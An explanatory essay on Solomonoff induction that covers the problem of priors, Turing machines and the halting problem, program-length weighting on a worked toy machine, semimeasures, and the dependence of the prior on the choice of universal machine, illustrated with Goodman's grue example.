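# Solomonoff induction and the gap between ideal and bounded reasoners

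## Predicting the next observation: the problem and the tools

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of learning from data. It describes an ideal reasoner, with unlimited time, memory and computation, that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. Shorter programs start with higher probabilities than longer ones. As data come in, the reasoner revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and uses them to predict what comes next. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published a first version of the theory in 1960.

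No real computer can carry out the full procedure, and opinions differ on what it achieves even as an ideal. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it solves the problem of formalizing inductive reasoning, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Universal Prediction* (2018), concludes that no prediction method, including Solomonoff's, can be universal. Both sides accept the same theorems and disagree mostly about their significance.

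### One bit at a time

The theory deals only with predicting a string of bits, one at a time. Before each bit, a forecaster who has seen all the earlier ones states a probability that the next will be 1. The forecaster then receives a penalty, or loss, that depends on the probability they gave to the bit that arrived. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1 whichever bit arrives. The loss is 3 if the forecaster gave the actual bit a probability of 1/8, zero if they gave it 1, and infinite if they gave it 0.

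Many problems can be written as predicting the next symbol in a sequence. To classify objects, for example, Rathmanner and Hutter write down the first object, then its class, then the second object and its class, and so on up to a new object whose class is unknown. The missing class is the next symbol. Fitting a curve to points works the same way. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost all problems of induction, and perhaps all, take this form.

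Sterkenburg adopts the set-up too, and acknowledges what it leaves out. Scientists want theories as well as forecasts. They choose their experiments instead of waiting for the next bit, and they often get their data all at once. Someone also has to encode the observations as bits before forecasting starts, and the forecasts depend on the encoding. These omissions matter, but the simplified problem still contains the central difficulty of induction, and a sequence of nine bits is enough to show it.

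Sterkenburg gives the example of the string 010011000. On one reading, the runs grow by one each round, from one 0 and one 1 to two of each and then three of each, so the next bit is 1. On another, the runs double, so four of each follow two of each and the next bit is 0. Both readings fit all the bits so far. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the mid-twentieth century that advice to extrapolate past patterns is empty until somebody specifies which patterns.

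From here on, a *hypothesis* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next bit, given the bits so far. Two examples are "every bit is 1" and "each bit is the toss of a fair coin". The probability a hypothesis gives to a whole string is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit in turn. The fair-coin hypothesis gives every four-bit string a probability of 1/16, while "every bit is 1" gives 1111 a probability of 1 and the other fifteen strings a probability of 0.

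### Bayes' rule and where it has to start

Suppose a forecaster considers only those two hypotheses. They are its *hypothesis space*, the set of hypotheses it gives nonzero probability before seeing any data. The starting probabilities are the *prior*. Let the prior be 1/10 for "every bit is 1" and 9/10 for the fair coin, and let the first four bits be 1111.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gave to the data, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

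P(H | data) = P(H) × P(data | H) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The product is 1/10 × 1 = 0.1 for "every bit is 1" and 9/10 × 1/16, or about 0.056, for the fair coin. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.64 and 0.36, so "every bit is 1" is now the more probable hypothesis, although it started at only 1/10. The forecaster then averages the two hypotheses' predictions for the fifth bit using these weights, which gives a probability of 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 1/2 = 0.82 that it is 1.

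Nothing in the calculation justified the 1/10. Other starting points lead elsewhere on the same four bits:

| Prior for "every bit is 1" | Probability after 1111 | Forecast that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 1/10 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 1/1000 | 0.016 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A small prior only delays learning. The forecaster who began at 1/1000 needs ten 1s in a row before "every bit is 1" becomes the likelier hypothesis. If the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero even after a million 1s, because zero times anything is zero.

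Bayes' rule specifies how to revise probabilities but not how to choose the initial ones, which is the *problem of the priors*. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* describes this as the question of how anyone can assign a probability to a hypothesis before observing any data, and calls it conceptually harder than the rest of the calculation.

The classical answer is indifference, which means treating possibilities alike when there is no reason to prefer one to another. But there are several ways to do this. One is to give every string of the same length the same probability. Then 11110 and 11111 are equally probable, so the probability of another 1 after 1111 is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 after a million 1s. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered this prior and rejected it because a forecaster who uses it never learns anything.

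Alternatively, one could treat each possible *number* of 1s as equally probable and divide that probability evenly among the strings with that many 1s. This leads to Laplace's rule of succession. If k of the first t bits were 1s, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (k + 1)/(t + 2). After 1111 this is 5/6, which seems sensible. But the formula ignores the order of the bits, so after 01010101 it gives 1/2, and it stays at about 1/2 however long the alternation continues.

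Under the rule of succession, the probability of a general law also rises very slowly as confirming observations accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter work out a case with a million ravens, of which an observer has seen a thousand, all black. The probability that all million are black is 1,001/1,000,001, about 0.1 per cent, so the observer would be nearly certain that a non-black raven exists. They take this as a reason to reject the uniform prior behind the rule, which seems right.

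Both priors come from the same principle, but only one of them makes learning possible. Sterkenburg draws here on the philosopher Colin Howson, who connected the matter to David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that past experience cannot justify trusting past experience, because any such appeal assumes what it is meant to justify. Howson holds that Bayesians do not escape this problem, because their prior contains the assumption that the future will resemble the past in certain ways. For him, the merit of the Bayesian method is that one can see exactly where that assumption is made.

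### Programs, machines and the halting problem

Solomonoff looked for a prior in the theory of computation. A program here is a finite list of instructions that someone could follow without thinking. Alan Turing made this idea exact in 1936 by describing an idealized clerk with a pencil and an endless paper tape divided into squares. The clerk looks at one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many "states of mind". Each instruction applies to a particular state and symbol. When the clerk is in that state and reads that symbol, the clerk writes a specified symbol or moves one square left or right, and the instruction may also change the clerk's state. If the clerk reaches a final state, the work ends and whatever is on the tape is the result. A mechanism that does the clerk's work is called a *Turing machine*.

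A Turing machine is a simple device, yet every serious attempt to define a mechanical procedure has led to the same class of computable functions. Hardly anyone disputes the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules.

A Turing machine does one job, which its table of instructions determines. That table is text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing showed how to build a single machine, called a *universal machine*, that reads the description of any other Turing machine, along with that machine's input, and does what that machine would have done. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its finite memory, because the same hardware can run different programs.

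Two properties of programs matter for Solomonoff induction. First, every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list all programs, shortest first, and each will eventually appear. Second, every program has a length in bits. This length depends on the universal machine the program is written for, and any given task has infinitely many programs, most of them longer than necessary.

Some programs never stop. This is easy to see when a machine returns to exactly the same configuration as before, because it must then repeat itself forever. It is harder to tell for a program that searches the whole numbers for one with some property. That program halts only if such a number exists, so predicting whether it will halt requires working out whether the number exists. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, and Turing proved that no program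 can do this for every program and input.

Suppose someone had written a perfect checker, a program that takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and prints "yes" if that program halts on that input and "no" if it doesn't. We could then use the checker to build a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the checker prints "yes" and halts if it prints "no".

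We can now give Contrary its own text as input. If Contrary stops, the checker must have printed "no", and if it runs forever, the checker must have printed "yes". The checker is wrong in both cases, so there is no perfect checker.

Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it halts, but no general method can distinguish a program that will never finish from one that needs more time. This is a problem for using programs as hypotheses, because some programs print a few correct bits and then nothing more, and no test can identify all of them.

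### From Carnap's Chicago to Levin's Moscow

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946, and Carnap was among his teachers. Carnap was then developing an *inductive logic*, in which logic alone would determine how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, much as it determines what follows from a set of premises. Solomonoff kept Carnap's method of prediction, which he describes in *Notes on Scientific Method*. Carnap represented each possible universe by a long string of symbols, gave every string a probability, and made predictions from the probabilities of the possible continuations. This method did not strictly require scientific laws.

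Solomonoff liked that, but he thought Carnap's way of assigning the probabilities was unreasonable. Sterkenburg quotes him as saying that they depended heavily on the language used to describe the universe, and that the data counted for less as the language became richer. Hilary Putnam later attacked Carnap's programme on different grounds, arguing that no computable method could learn every computable pattern. Little record of the contact between Solomonoff and Carnap survives on Carnap's side. Sterkenburg knows only of four pages of technical notes from March 1951, headed "R.J. Solomonoff".

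The other ingredient came from engineers. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, by his widow Grace Solomonoff (2026), describes how Claude Shannon's theory of information led him to think about how few bits could store a given body of data. Shannon had tied information to probability, so a good answer should yield probabilities as well. But a code designed for a particular string can store it in a single bit, so Solomonoff needed a restriction on codes that was not arbitrary. He found it in the Turing machine, which he learned about from Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy in the 1950s.

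Solomonoff was also at the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount an exchange there that came close to the eventual theory. McCarthy proposed that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues was not a problem of that form. McCarthy then wondered whether, if a machine was seen to print the start of the sequence and keep going, its continuation would be a reasonable forecast. The discussion went no further.

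Four years later Solomonoff had the missing idea of weighting all such machines by the length of their descriptions. He issued a report in February 1960 and a revision in November, through the small research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that employed him. The report went to Air Force contractors with even a vague interest in the subject. Two journal papers followed in March and June 1964. They contained many ideas but were loosely executed, as Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract of the first: "Few rigorous results are presented." One elementary difficulty was that if a binary string of n bits has weight 2<sup>−n</sup>, the strings of any one length have a total weight of 1, so the weights of all strings add up to infinity. Solomonoff handled this with an ad hoc fix.

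Andrei Kolmogorov, in Moscow, arrived at part of the same idea while trying to define what makes a string random. In 1965 he published a measure of a string's complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Solomonoff had used the same quantity five years earlier as a step towards his probabilities. Kolmogorov acknowledged this once he knew of it, from 1968 onward, and according to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's papers received little attention until then. Gregory Chaitin, in the United States, reached a definition of complexity independently, and Gács and Vitányi count him as its third inventor. The measure is nevertheless known as "Kolmogorov complexity".

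In work published around 1970, Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave the probabilities a rigorous definition. He found Solomonoff's informal style hard to follow and built his own framework, in which the infinite sum no longer arises. The version used today is essentially Levin's, so Sterkenburg calls it the Solomonoff–Levin measure.

In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi judges that these results "partially resolve" the problem of the priors, because one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. He cautions that nobody can compute this distribution. According to Grace Solomonoff, Ray Solomonoff saw its incomputability as an advantage, because any computable system leaves some descriptions of the data out of its search and will never consider them, even in infinite time.

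People consider very few of the possible rules when they predict. Someone who looks at 010011000 may think of two rules, or five, and their forecast gives no weight to any others. The ideal reasoner has unlimited time to compute, and it never needs to think of a new rule because it gave every program a share of the probability before the first bit arrived. It is not obvious how much of its power comes from the unlimited computation and how much from starting with every program.

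## How programs are weighted by their length

Before seeing any data, the ideal reasoner has to divide a total probability of 1 among infinitely many programs. Solomonoff's method feeds random coin flips to a universal machine as input. The prior probability of a string is then the chance that the machine's output starts with that string. This favours short programs without a separate rule, because random flips are more likely to spell out a given short program than a given long one.

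### A machine fed with coin flips

The procedure needs a machine that prints output as it runs. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes the usual design, called a *monotone machine*. The machine reads an input tape one bit at a time without going back, adds bits to an output tape without ever erasing any, and does its working on a third tape. It may print several bits or none between one input bit and the next, and it may eventually stop reading and go on printing forever. The bits it reads are its program.

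Suppose a fair coin toss determines each input bit the machine reads. The tosses produce a particular two-bit program with probability 1/4 and a particular three-bit program with probability 1/8. This probability is the program's weight. Each extra bit halves it because one more toss has to match, so a program of ℓ bits has weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>.

To find the probability of a string x, we add up the weights of the programs that make the output start with x. This could easily count the same tosses twice. If the program 00 produces x, then so does every longer input that starts with 00, and the 1/4 already includes all of those. So we count only the *minimal programs* for x, which are those whose output starts with x although no shorter beginning of the same program would have been enough. Writing ℓ(p) for the length of program p, the *Solomonoff prior* is

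M(x) = the sum of 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup> over all minimal programs p for x

where the machine is universal. M(x) is the probability that the sequence *starts* with x, so M(0) includes the probabilities of 00 and 01.

Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same weights by counting. They take all inputs of some large length L and treat them as equally probable, since there is no reason to prefer any of them. A program of ℓ bits begins 2<sup>L−ℓ</sup> of these inputs, because any bits can follow it. Its share of the total is therefore 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so treating all inputs equally gives shorter programs more weight.

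Prediction needs only one more step. If x has arrived so far, and x1 stands for x followed by a 1, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(x1) ÷ M(x)

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability.

### A toy machine, worked in full

Nobody can calculate M for a universal machine, but the very simple machine below, which is not universal, illustrates the calculation. The first two bits of its input determine what it does.

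| Program | What the machine does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | prints 0s forever | 1/4 |
| 01 | runs forever and prints nothing | 1/4 |
| 10abc | reads three bits abc, then prints them over and over | 1/32 for each of the eight choices of abc |
| 11 | copies the rest of its input to the output | 1/4, shared among all possible continuations |

Suppose the first three bits are 000. Program 00 prints them, and its weight is 1/4, or 8/32. Program 10000 also prints them, with weight 1/32. The copying program prints them if its next three input bits are 000, and that input, 11000, also has weight 1/32. No other program fits, because 01 prints nothing and each of the other seven repeating programs prints a 1 among its first three bits. The weights therefore add up to M(000) = 10/32.

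The counting argument gives the same figures. Of the 32 possible five-bit inputs, eight start with 00, one is 10000 and one is 11000.

Dividing each surviving weight by the total gives posterior probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This is Bayes' rule in a simple form. A program with a fixed output gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0, so the rule strikes out the programs that got a bit wrong and rescales the rest. The first two survivors print another 0 for certain, while the copying program prints whatever the next toss happens to be. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore

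0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95 = 19/20

The ratio of priors agrees, since M(0000) is 19/64 and M(000) is 20/64.

After three 0s, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of only 4/5 that the next bit is 0, and it needs eighteen 0s to reach 19/20. The toy machine reaches 19/20 sooner because, before any data arrive, it assigns a weight of 9/32 to one exact law, "every bit is 0". Program 00 contributes 1/4 of that weight and program 10000 contributes 1/32. The two programs have identical outputs, so they count as one hypothesis about the data, and its probability after 000 is 0.9.

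The machine predicts other data badly. A sequence that starts 0101 rules out every program except the copying one, and the forecast stays at 1/2 however long the alternation continues, because this machine has no program for alternation. A universal machine has programs for alternation, the binary digits of π and every other pattern that a computation can produce.

### Why the weights do not add up to infinity

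The weights of the minimal programs for x have a finite total, unlike the weights in Solomonoff's first version. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, and a set of strings with this property is called *prefix-free*. By *Kraft's inequality*, the sum of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> over the strings in any prefix-free set is at most 1, where ℓ is the length of each string.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) uses a line from 0 to 1 to prove that the values 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> for the strings in a prefix-free set, where ℓ is a string's length in bits, add up to at most 1. Strings that start with 0 belong to the left half of the line and strings that start with 1 to the right half, and each further bit chooses the left or right half of what remains. A string of ℓ bits therefore has a stretch of length 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. For example, 00 runs from 0 to 1/4, 10000 from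 1/2 to 17/32, and 11000 from 3/4 to 25/32. Two stretches overlap only when one string is the beginning of the other. This never happens in a prefix-free set, so the total length of its stretches cannot exceed the length of the line.

So M(x) is never more than 1. The probabilities of all strings of a given length also add up to at most 1, because no input can make the output start with two different strings of the same length, such as 000 and 001.

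The converse also holds. If the sum for a list of lengths is at most 1, we can construct a prefix-free set of codes with those lengths by cutting stretches of the right sizes from the left end of the line, longest first, and reading a code off each one. For example, lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 give the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111.

A universal machine relies on such codes because it must read a description of another machine and then that machine's input, with no marker between them. The description therefore has to show where it ends. One way is to state its length first, a method that *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains in detail. Gács estimates that a description of n bits grows to about n + 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits, plus a constant, so a thousand bits become roughly 1,020.

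### Probability that leaks away

The toy machine's forecast for the very first bit has something odd about it. M(0) is 1/4 from program 00, plus 1/8 from the four repeating programs that begin with 0, plus 1/8 from the copying program, which makes 1/2. M(1) is 1/8 from the repeating programs and 1/8 from the copying program, or 1/4. So

M(0) + M(1) = 3/4

The missing quarter belongs to program 01, which never prints a first bit. In a probability distribution, the probabilities of a string's two continuations must add up to the probability of the string. They can add up to less in a *semimeasure*, which requires only that M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) for every string x and that the empty string has a value of at most 1.

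We could repair the toy machine by deleting program 01. This is impossible on a universal machine, because the halting problem prevents anyone from identifying all the programs that stop printing. Wood and colleagues prove that the loss also recurs at every step. For any program that prints x and possibly more, a second program can run the first, count the bits it prints, and stop when the count reaches the length of x. The second program is longer only by a fixed amount plus the bits needed to state the length of x. So after every string, some definite fraction of the remaining probability belongs to programs that will print nothing more.

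In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls this the semimeasure problem. It is serious for a Bayesian because the usual arguments that rational degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms apply here too. Someone whose probabilities break the axioms will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Neth describes two remedies.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* interprets the gap as the probability that the sequence ends, and compares this to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objects that if bits can encode any prediction problem, they could have encoded the end of the sequence as well. This objection seems fair, and he concludes that semimeasures are mainly a formal necessity.

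The other remedy is *normalization*, which rescales the two continuations at each step so that nothing is missing:

M<sub>norm</sub>(x1) = M<sub>norm</sub>(x) × M(x1) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1))

and likewise for x0, starting from a value of 1 for the empty string. The toy machine's first forecast becomes 2/3 for 0 and 1/3 for 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that rescaling never makes a string less probable, so the normalized prior predicts as well as M does.

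Normalization, however, makes the prior harder to approximate. M is *lower semicomputable*, which means that a program can approach its values from below. The program runs all inputs in parallel and adds an input's weight to the estimate for x whenever that input prints x. The estimate never falls as it approaches M(x), although we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is. Normalization divides one such estimate by a sum of others, so the result can move up or down as they improve. The normalized prior is therefore only *limit-computable*, which means that the estimates eventually converge on the right value but can get worse along the way. Neth adds that there is more than one way to normalize, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

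### The same prior as a weighted average

We can also read the toy machine as four smaller machines. The first two input bits select one of them, each with probability 1/4, and the remaining coin flips are its input. The prior is then an average:

M(x) = ¼ Zeros(x) + ¼ Silent(x) + ¼ Repeat(x) + ¼ Copy(x)

where each term on the right is the probability that the smaller machine's output starts with x. For 000 the four values are 1, 0, 1/8 and 1/8, and the average is again 10/32.

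Copy(x) halves with each bit of x, so it is the fair-coin hypothesis. Every program on the toy machine follows fixed rules, and the randomness comes from the input. In the input 11000, the first two bits account for the prior probability of the fair-coin hypothesis, and the last three account for the 1/8 it gives to the data.

Other chance hypotheses work the same way. A program could read its input two bits at a time and print a 1 only when both are 1s, so that it behaves like a coin that lands on 1 a quarter of the time. Rathmanner and Hutter note that every probabilistic hypothesis is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic ones. In their example, there is a cat behind one of two doors and a dog behind the other. A person who is 60 per cent sure that the cat is behind the first door is making a probabilistic forecast, although each possibility is definite.

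A sequence can also be partly random and partly deterministic. Gács gives the example of a sequence in which the decimal digits of π alternate with random digits. The predictions from M approach certainty at the positions of the π digits, and approach a probability of 1/10 for each digit at the random positions. M needs no advance information that there are two kinds of position.

A universal machine has infinitely many smaller machines inside it. The first part of its program is a code for some monotone machine, and the rest is that machine's input. Any monotone machine fed with coin flips gives a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine in this way (apart from a technicality about the empty string). Writing these semimeasures as ν<sub>1</sub>, ν<sub>2</sub> and so on, we get the *mixture form* of the prior:

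M(x) = w<sub>1</sub>ν<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub>ν<sub>2</sub>(x) + w<sub>3</sub>ν<sub>3</sub>(x) + …

Each hypothesis ν<sub>i</sub> has a positive weight w<sub>i</sub> = 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length of the code for machine i. By Kraft's inequality, the weights add up to at most 1. M is the Bayesian average of all the hypotheses under these weights.

So every Solomonoff prior is a mixture. Wood and colleagues proved that the converse also holds. If the weights are positive, add up to at most 1, and can be approached from below by a program, then some universal machine has exactly that mixture as its Solomonoff prior. To build this machine, we split each weight into powers of 1/2. For example, a machine that should have weight 3/8 gets one code of two bits and another of three, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. By the converse of Kraft's inequality, there is room for all the codes. Earlier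 work had shown only that each form was within a constant factor of the other.

Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, noticed a gap in this proof. Two different machines can produce the same semimeasure, so a list of machines may cover every semimeasure and still leave out some machines. The machine built from such a list might not be universal. He closed the gap by showing that the list can always include a universal machine. The theorem therefore still holds, and feeding coin flips to universal machines defines the same class of priors as taking weighted mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. In *Solomonoff Induction* he calls the combined result a representation theorem.

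No term in the mixture is negative, so M(x) is at least w<sub>i</sub>ν<sub>i</sub>(x) for every hypothesis on the list. In the toy machine, every string has at least a quarter of the probability that a fair coin would give it. One prior *dominates* another if it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including every computable measure (a full probability distribution whose values a program can calculate).

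Some priors dominate everything on the list without being mixtures of the required kind. Wood and colleagues construct one by adjusting M so that 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2 as the first bit. This prior can't be such a mixture because it loses no probability at the first step, and every such mixture loses some.

The 2015 paper also bears on what the halving means, because it shows that the coin need not be fair. If the coin lands on 1 three times in four, the two-bit program 00 has a probability of 1/16 and the four-bit program 1111 has a probability of about 0.32, so a longer program can far outweigh a shorter one. Yet the class of priors stays the same, because for every universal machine fed by the biased coin, another universal machine produces the same prior from a fair coin. Sterkenburg proves this for any computable source of input bits that gives no single infinite sequence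 a positive probability.

Solomonoff justified his prior by indifference between inputs of equal length and by Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, where "simpler" means "having a shorter description". Both justifications depend on the fair coin. Since the same priors arise without it, Sterkenburg suspects that the prior's connections to indifference and Occam's razor are products of one way of writing the definition. This considerably weakens the counting argument as a defence of Occam's razor, because its arithmetic, though correct, depends on a choice of coin that makes no difference to the class of priors.

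### All the programs or only the shortest

People often describe M as a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, and the two are closely related. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. In the version used here, programs are prefix-free and halt after printing x. M(x) adds up the weights of all programs that print x, however long, including those that continue printing afterwards. A string's probability can therefore come mostly from one short program or from many longer ones.

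If we count only programs that halt after printing x, Levin's *coding theorem* states that their total weight is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. As Gács puts it, an object with many long descriptions must also have a short one. This again follows from the reverse of Kraft's inequality, because if the programs for x have a large total weight, there is room on the line to give x a short code. A machine can assign these codes gradually, as its estimates of the totals rise.

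This does not hold for M itself. Rathmanner and Hutter's approximation of M(x) as 2<sup>−K(x)</sup>, which they justify by saying that the shortest program dominates the sum, is a useful rule of thumb but is not accurate up to a constant. On the toy machine, M of a string of a million 0s is more than 1/4, because program 00 prints the string and never has to stop. A program that halts after exactly a million 0s has to encode the number one million, and encoding a length n takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits for most n.

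A fairer comparison uses *monotone complexity*, written Km(x), which is the length of the shortest program whose output starts with x. Levin conjectured that M(x) would match 2<sup>−Km(x)</sup> up to a constant factor. Gács disproved this in 1983, as Schmidhuber recounts in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. For any fixed factor, there are strings for which the longer programs together outweigh the shortest by more than that factor. But the discrepancy is small compared with the length of the string. Gács's notes show that K(x) exceeds −log<sub>2</sub> M(x) by at most the number of bits needed to describe the length of x, plus a constant.

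A more obvious fault of forecasting from the shortest program alone is that the probabilities can add up to more than 1, even on the toy machine. The shortest program whose output starts with 0 has two bits, so its weight is 1/4. It is also the shortest program for 00, while the shortest for 01 is 1101, with a weight of 1/16. If we used these weights as probabilities, we would divide the weights for 00 and 01 by 1/4 to forecast the bit after a 0. That bit would be 0 with probability 1 and 1 with probability 1/4. These add up to 5/4, but the total can't exceed 1 even for a semimeasure.

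Hutter proves in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* that this happens at most steps on highly compressible sequences. When the shortest program already prints the next bit, the weight doesn't change, so none is left for the other bit. M avoids the problem because it counts every program and divides the weight between them.

The same choice comes up for the weights in the mixture. Rathmanner and Hutter weight each hypothesis by the length of its shortest description. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead uses the probability that a random code produces the hypothesis, which favours hypotheses with many equivalent codes as well as those with a short one. The paper finds that the two sets of weights have different mathematical properties, and that shortest descriptions are probably the better foundation for further theory.

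Hutter has also argued that weights based on shortest descriptions are the best possible, because no other permissible weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg's 2015 paper greatly weakens this claim. The list of hypotheses includes mixtures of its own members, so we can move weight from a mixture to its components without changing any forecast. Sterkenburg uses this to rewrite any mixture on the list so that its weights have the supposedly optimal property. He also shows that any such mixture can be written with computable weights that add up to exactly 1. Because a prior does not have a unique set of weights, it is risky to read much into any particular set.

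### What the halving adds

Some preference for early hypotheses is unavoidable when the list is infinite. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the hypotheses cannot all have the same probability, because the total would be zero if that probability were zero and infinite if it were any larger. Unequal probabilities must eventually become small. At most a thousand hypotheses can have a probability of 1/1000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1, so every hypothesis after the last of these has a probability below 1/1000. The same reasoning works for any other positive threshold.

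This argument gives very little reason to favour simpler programs. It holds for any order of listing, including a random one, and the probabilities can rise over any finite number of programs before they start to fall. A prior could favour programs of a million bits over all shorter ones and still be consistent with the argument.

The exponential form is more specific, since it fixes how fast the probabilities fall. The fall is gentler than it sounds. The number of bit strings doubles with each extra bit, so if we list them shortest first, the millionth has only 19 bits. Halving the weight for each bit therefore makes it roughly proportional to one over the string's position on the list. Weights of exactly that size would add up to infinity, but the few extra bits that a description needs to show where it ends are just enough to make the total finite. Gács's results show that the weights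 in any other prior that a program can approach from below are at most a constant factor larger than 2<sup>−K</sup>, even for complicated hypotheses.

The halving also puts the length of a program and the evidence for it on the same scale. Suppose the toy machine's data consist entirely of 1s. Program 10111 prints 1s forever and has a weight of 1/32, which stays fixed as the data come in. The copying program starts with a weight of 1/4, which halves with each observed bit because each bit takes another coin toss. After three 1s the weights are equal, because the repeating program's three extra bits are offset by three correct predictions of bits that the copying program leaves to chance. After thirteen 1s, the repeating program has 1,024 times the weight of the copying program. In general, a hypothesis that needs k more bits than its rival catches up once it has given the data 2<sup>k</sup>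 times the probability that its rival gave them.

None of this shows that the world is more likely to follow a short program than a long one. Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that the prior's proven successes come from dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. Dominance requires only that every hypothesis on the list has some positive weight. The size of the weight still matters when data are limited, because a hypothesis with less weight needs more evidence before it has much effect on the forecast.

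The probability of a string depends on the machine. The toy machine gives 000 a probability of 10/32 and 111 only 2/32, because it has a two-bit program for endless 0s and needs five bits for endless 1s. Another designer could have given the shorter program to endless 1s.

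## Does the choice of programming language matter?

Universal machines, like the toy machine, reflect their designers' choices. The shortest program for a pattern may be twenty bits long on one machine and two hundred on another, so each machine has its own Solomonoff prior. There are infinitely many universal machines, and choosing among them looks a lot like choosing a prior, which is the problem the theory was meant to solve.

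### A translator of fixed length

A short theorem limits how far any two machines can differ. Let U and V be universal machines. V can imitate any other machine, so there is a string of bits, t, that makes V treat whatever follows exactly as U would. If p is the shortest program that prints x on U, then t followed by p prints x on V. Hence

K<sub>V</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>U</sub>(x) + ℓ(t)

where K<sub>U</sub>(x) and K<sub>V</sub>(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x on the two machines. This is the *invariance theorem*. The translator t is the same for every x, so V never needs more than a fixed number of extra bits. Another translator, usually of a different length, does the same job in the other direction.

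This limit carries over to the priors. If V is fed coin flips, they begin with t with probability 2<sup>−ℓ(t)</sup>, and after reading t, V behaves like U fed with coin flips. So M<sub>V</sub>(x) is at least 2<sup>−ℓ(t)</sup> × M<sub>U</sub>(x) for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so each prior dominates the other.

The proof doesn't limit the translator's length. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and call the result s. We then build a machine V from U by adding one bit to the front of every program. If that bit is 1, V runs the rest of the program on U, and if it is 0, V prints s. V is universal because it can do everything U can with programs only one bit longer. V can print s from a single bit, but the shortest program that prints s on U is almost certainly about a million bits long, because there are too few short programs to print more than a tiny fraction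 of the million-bit strings. Any string that makes U simulate V must encode s, so it also has about a million bits. The corresponding factor between the priors, 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, has about 301,000 digits.

Sterkenburg points out that the invariance theorem is reassuring only if we fix the machines first. The difference in complexity per bit between two fixed machines then shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. But someone who chooses the machines after seeing the string can make the difference as large as they like.

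### Green, grue and gruesome

Goodman's best-known example of the trouble with extrapolating patterns concerns emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman calls something *grue* if it has been examined and is green, or has not yet been examined and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the next one examined will be blue, not green.

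Goodman argued that whether "green" is a simpler word than "grue" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" has to mention observation. But suppose a language has "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", for things that are blue if already observed and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, and bleen otherwise".

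Neth applies the example to programs. In Python, a two-line program prints 0s forever, while a program that prints ten 0s followed by endless 1s needs a counter and several more lines. A forecaster whose prior is based on Python would therefore expect a run of ten 0s to continue. But Neth also describes "gruesome" universal machines, whose basic operations make the program that switches to 1s the shorter one. A forecaster who uses one of these machines would expect a 1 after the ten 0s.

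We can make the toy machine grue-like by changing one line of its table, so that program 00 prints ten 0s and then 1s forever.

| 0s observed so far | Probability of another 0, original machine | Probability of another 0, gruesome machine |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9991 | 0.9991 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.1114 |
| 11 | 0.9998 | 0.9981 |

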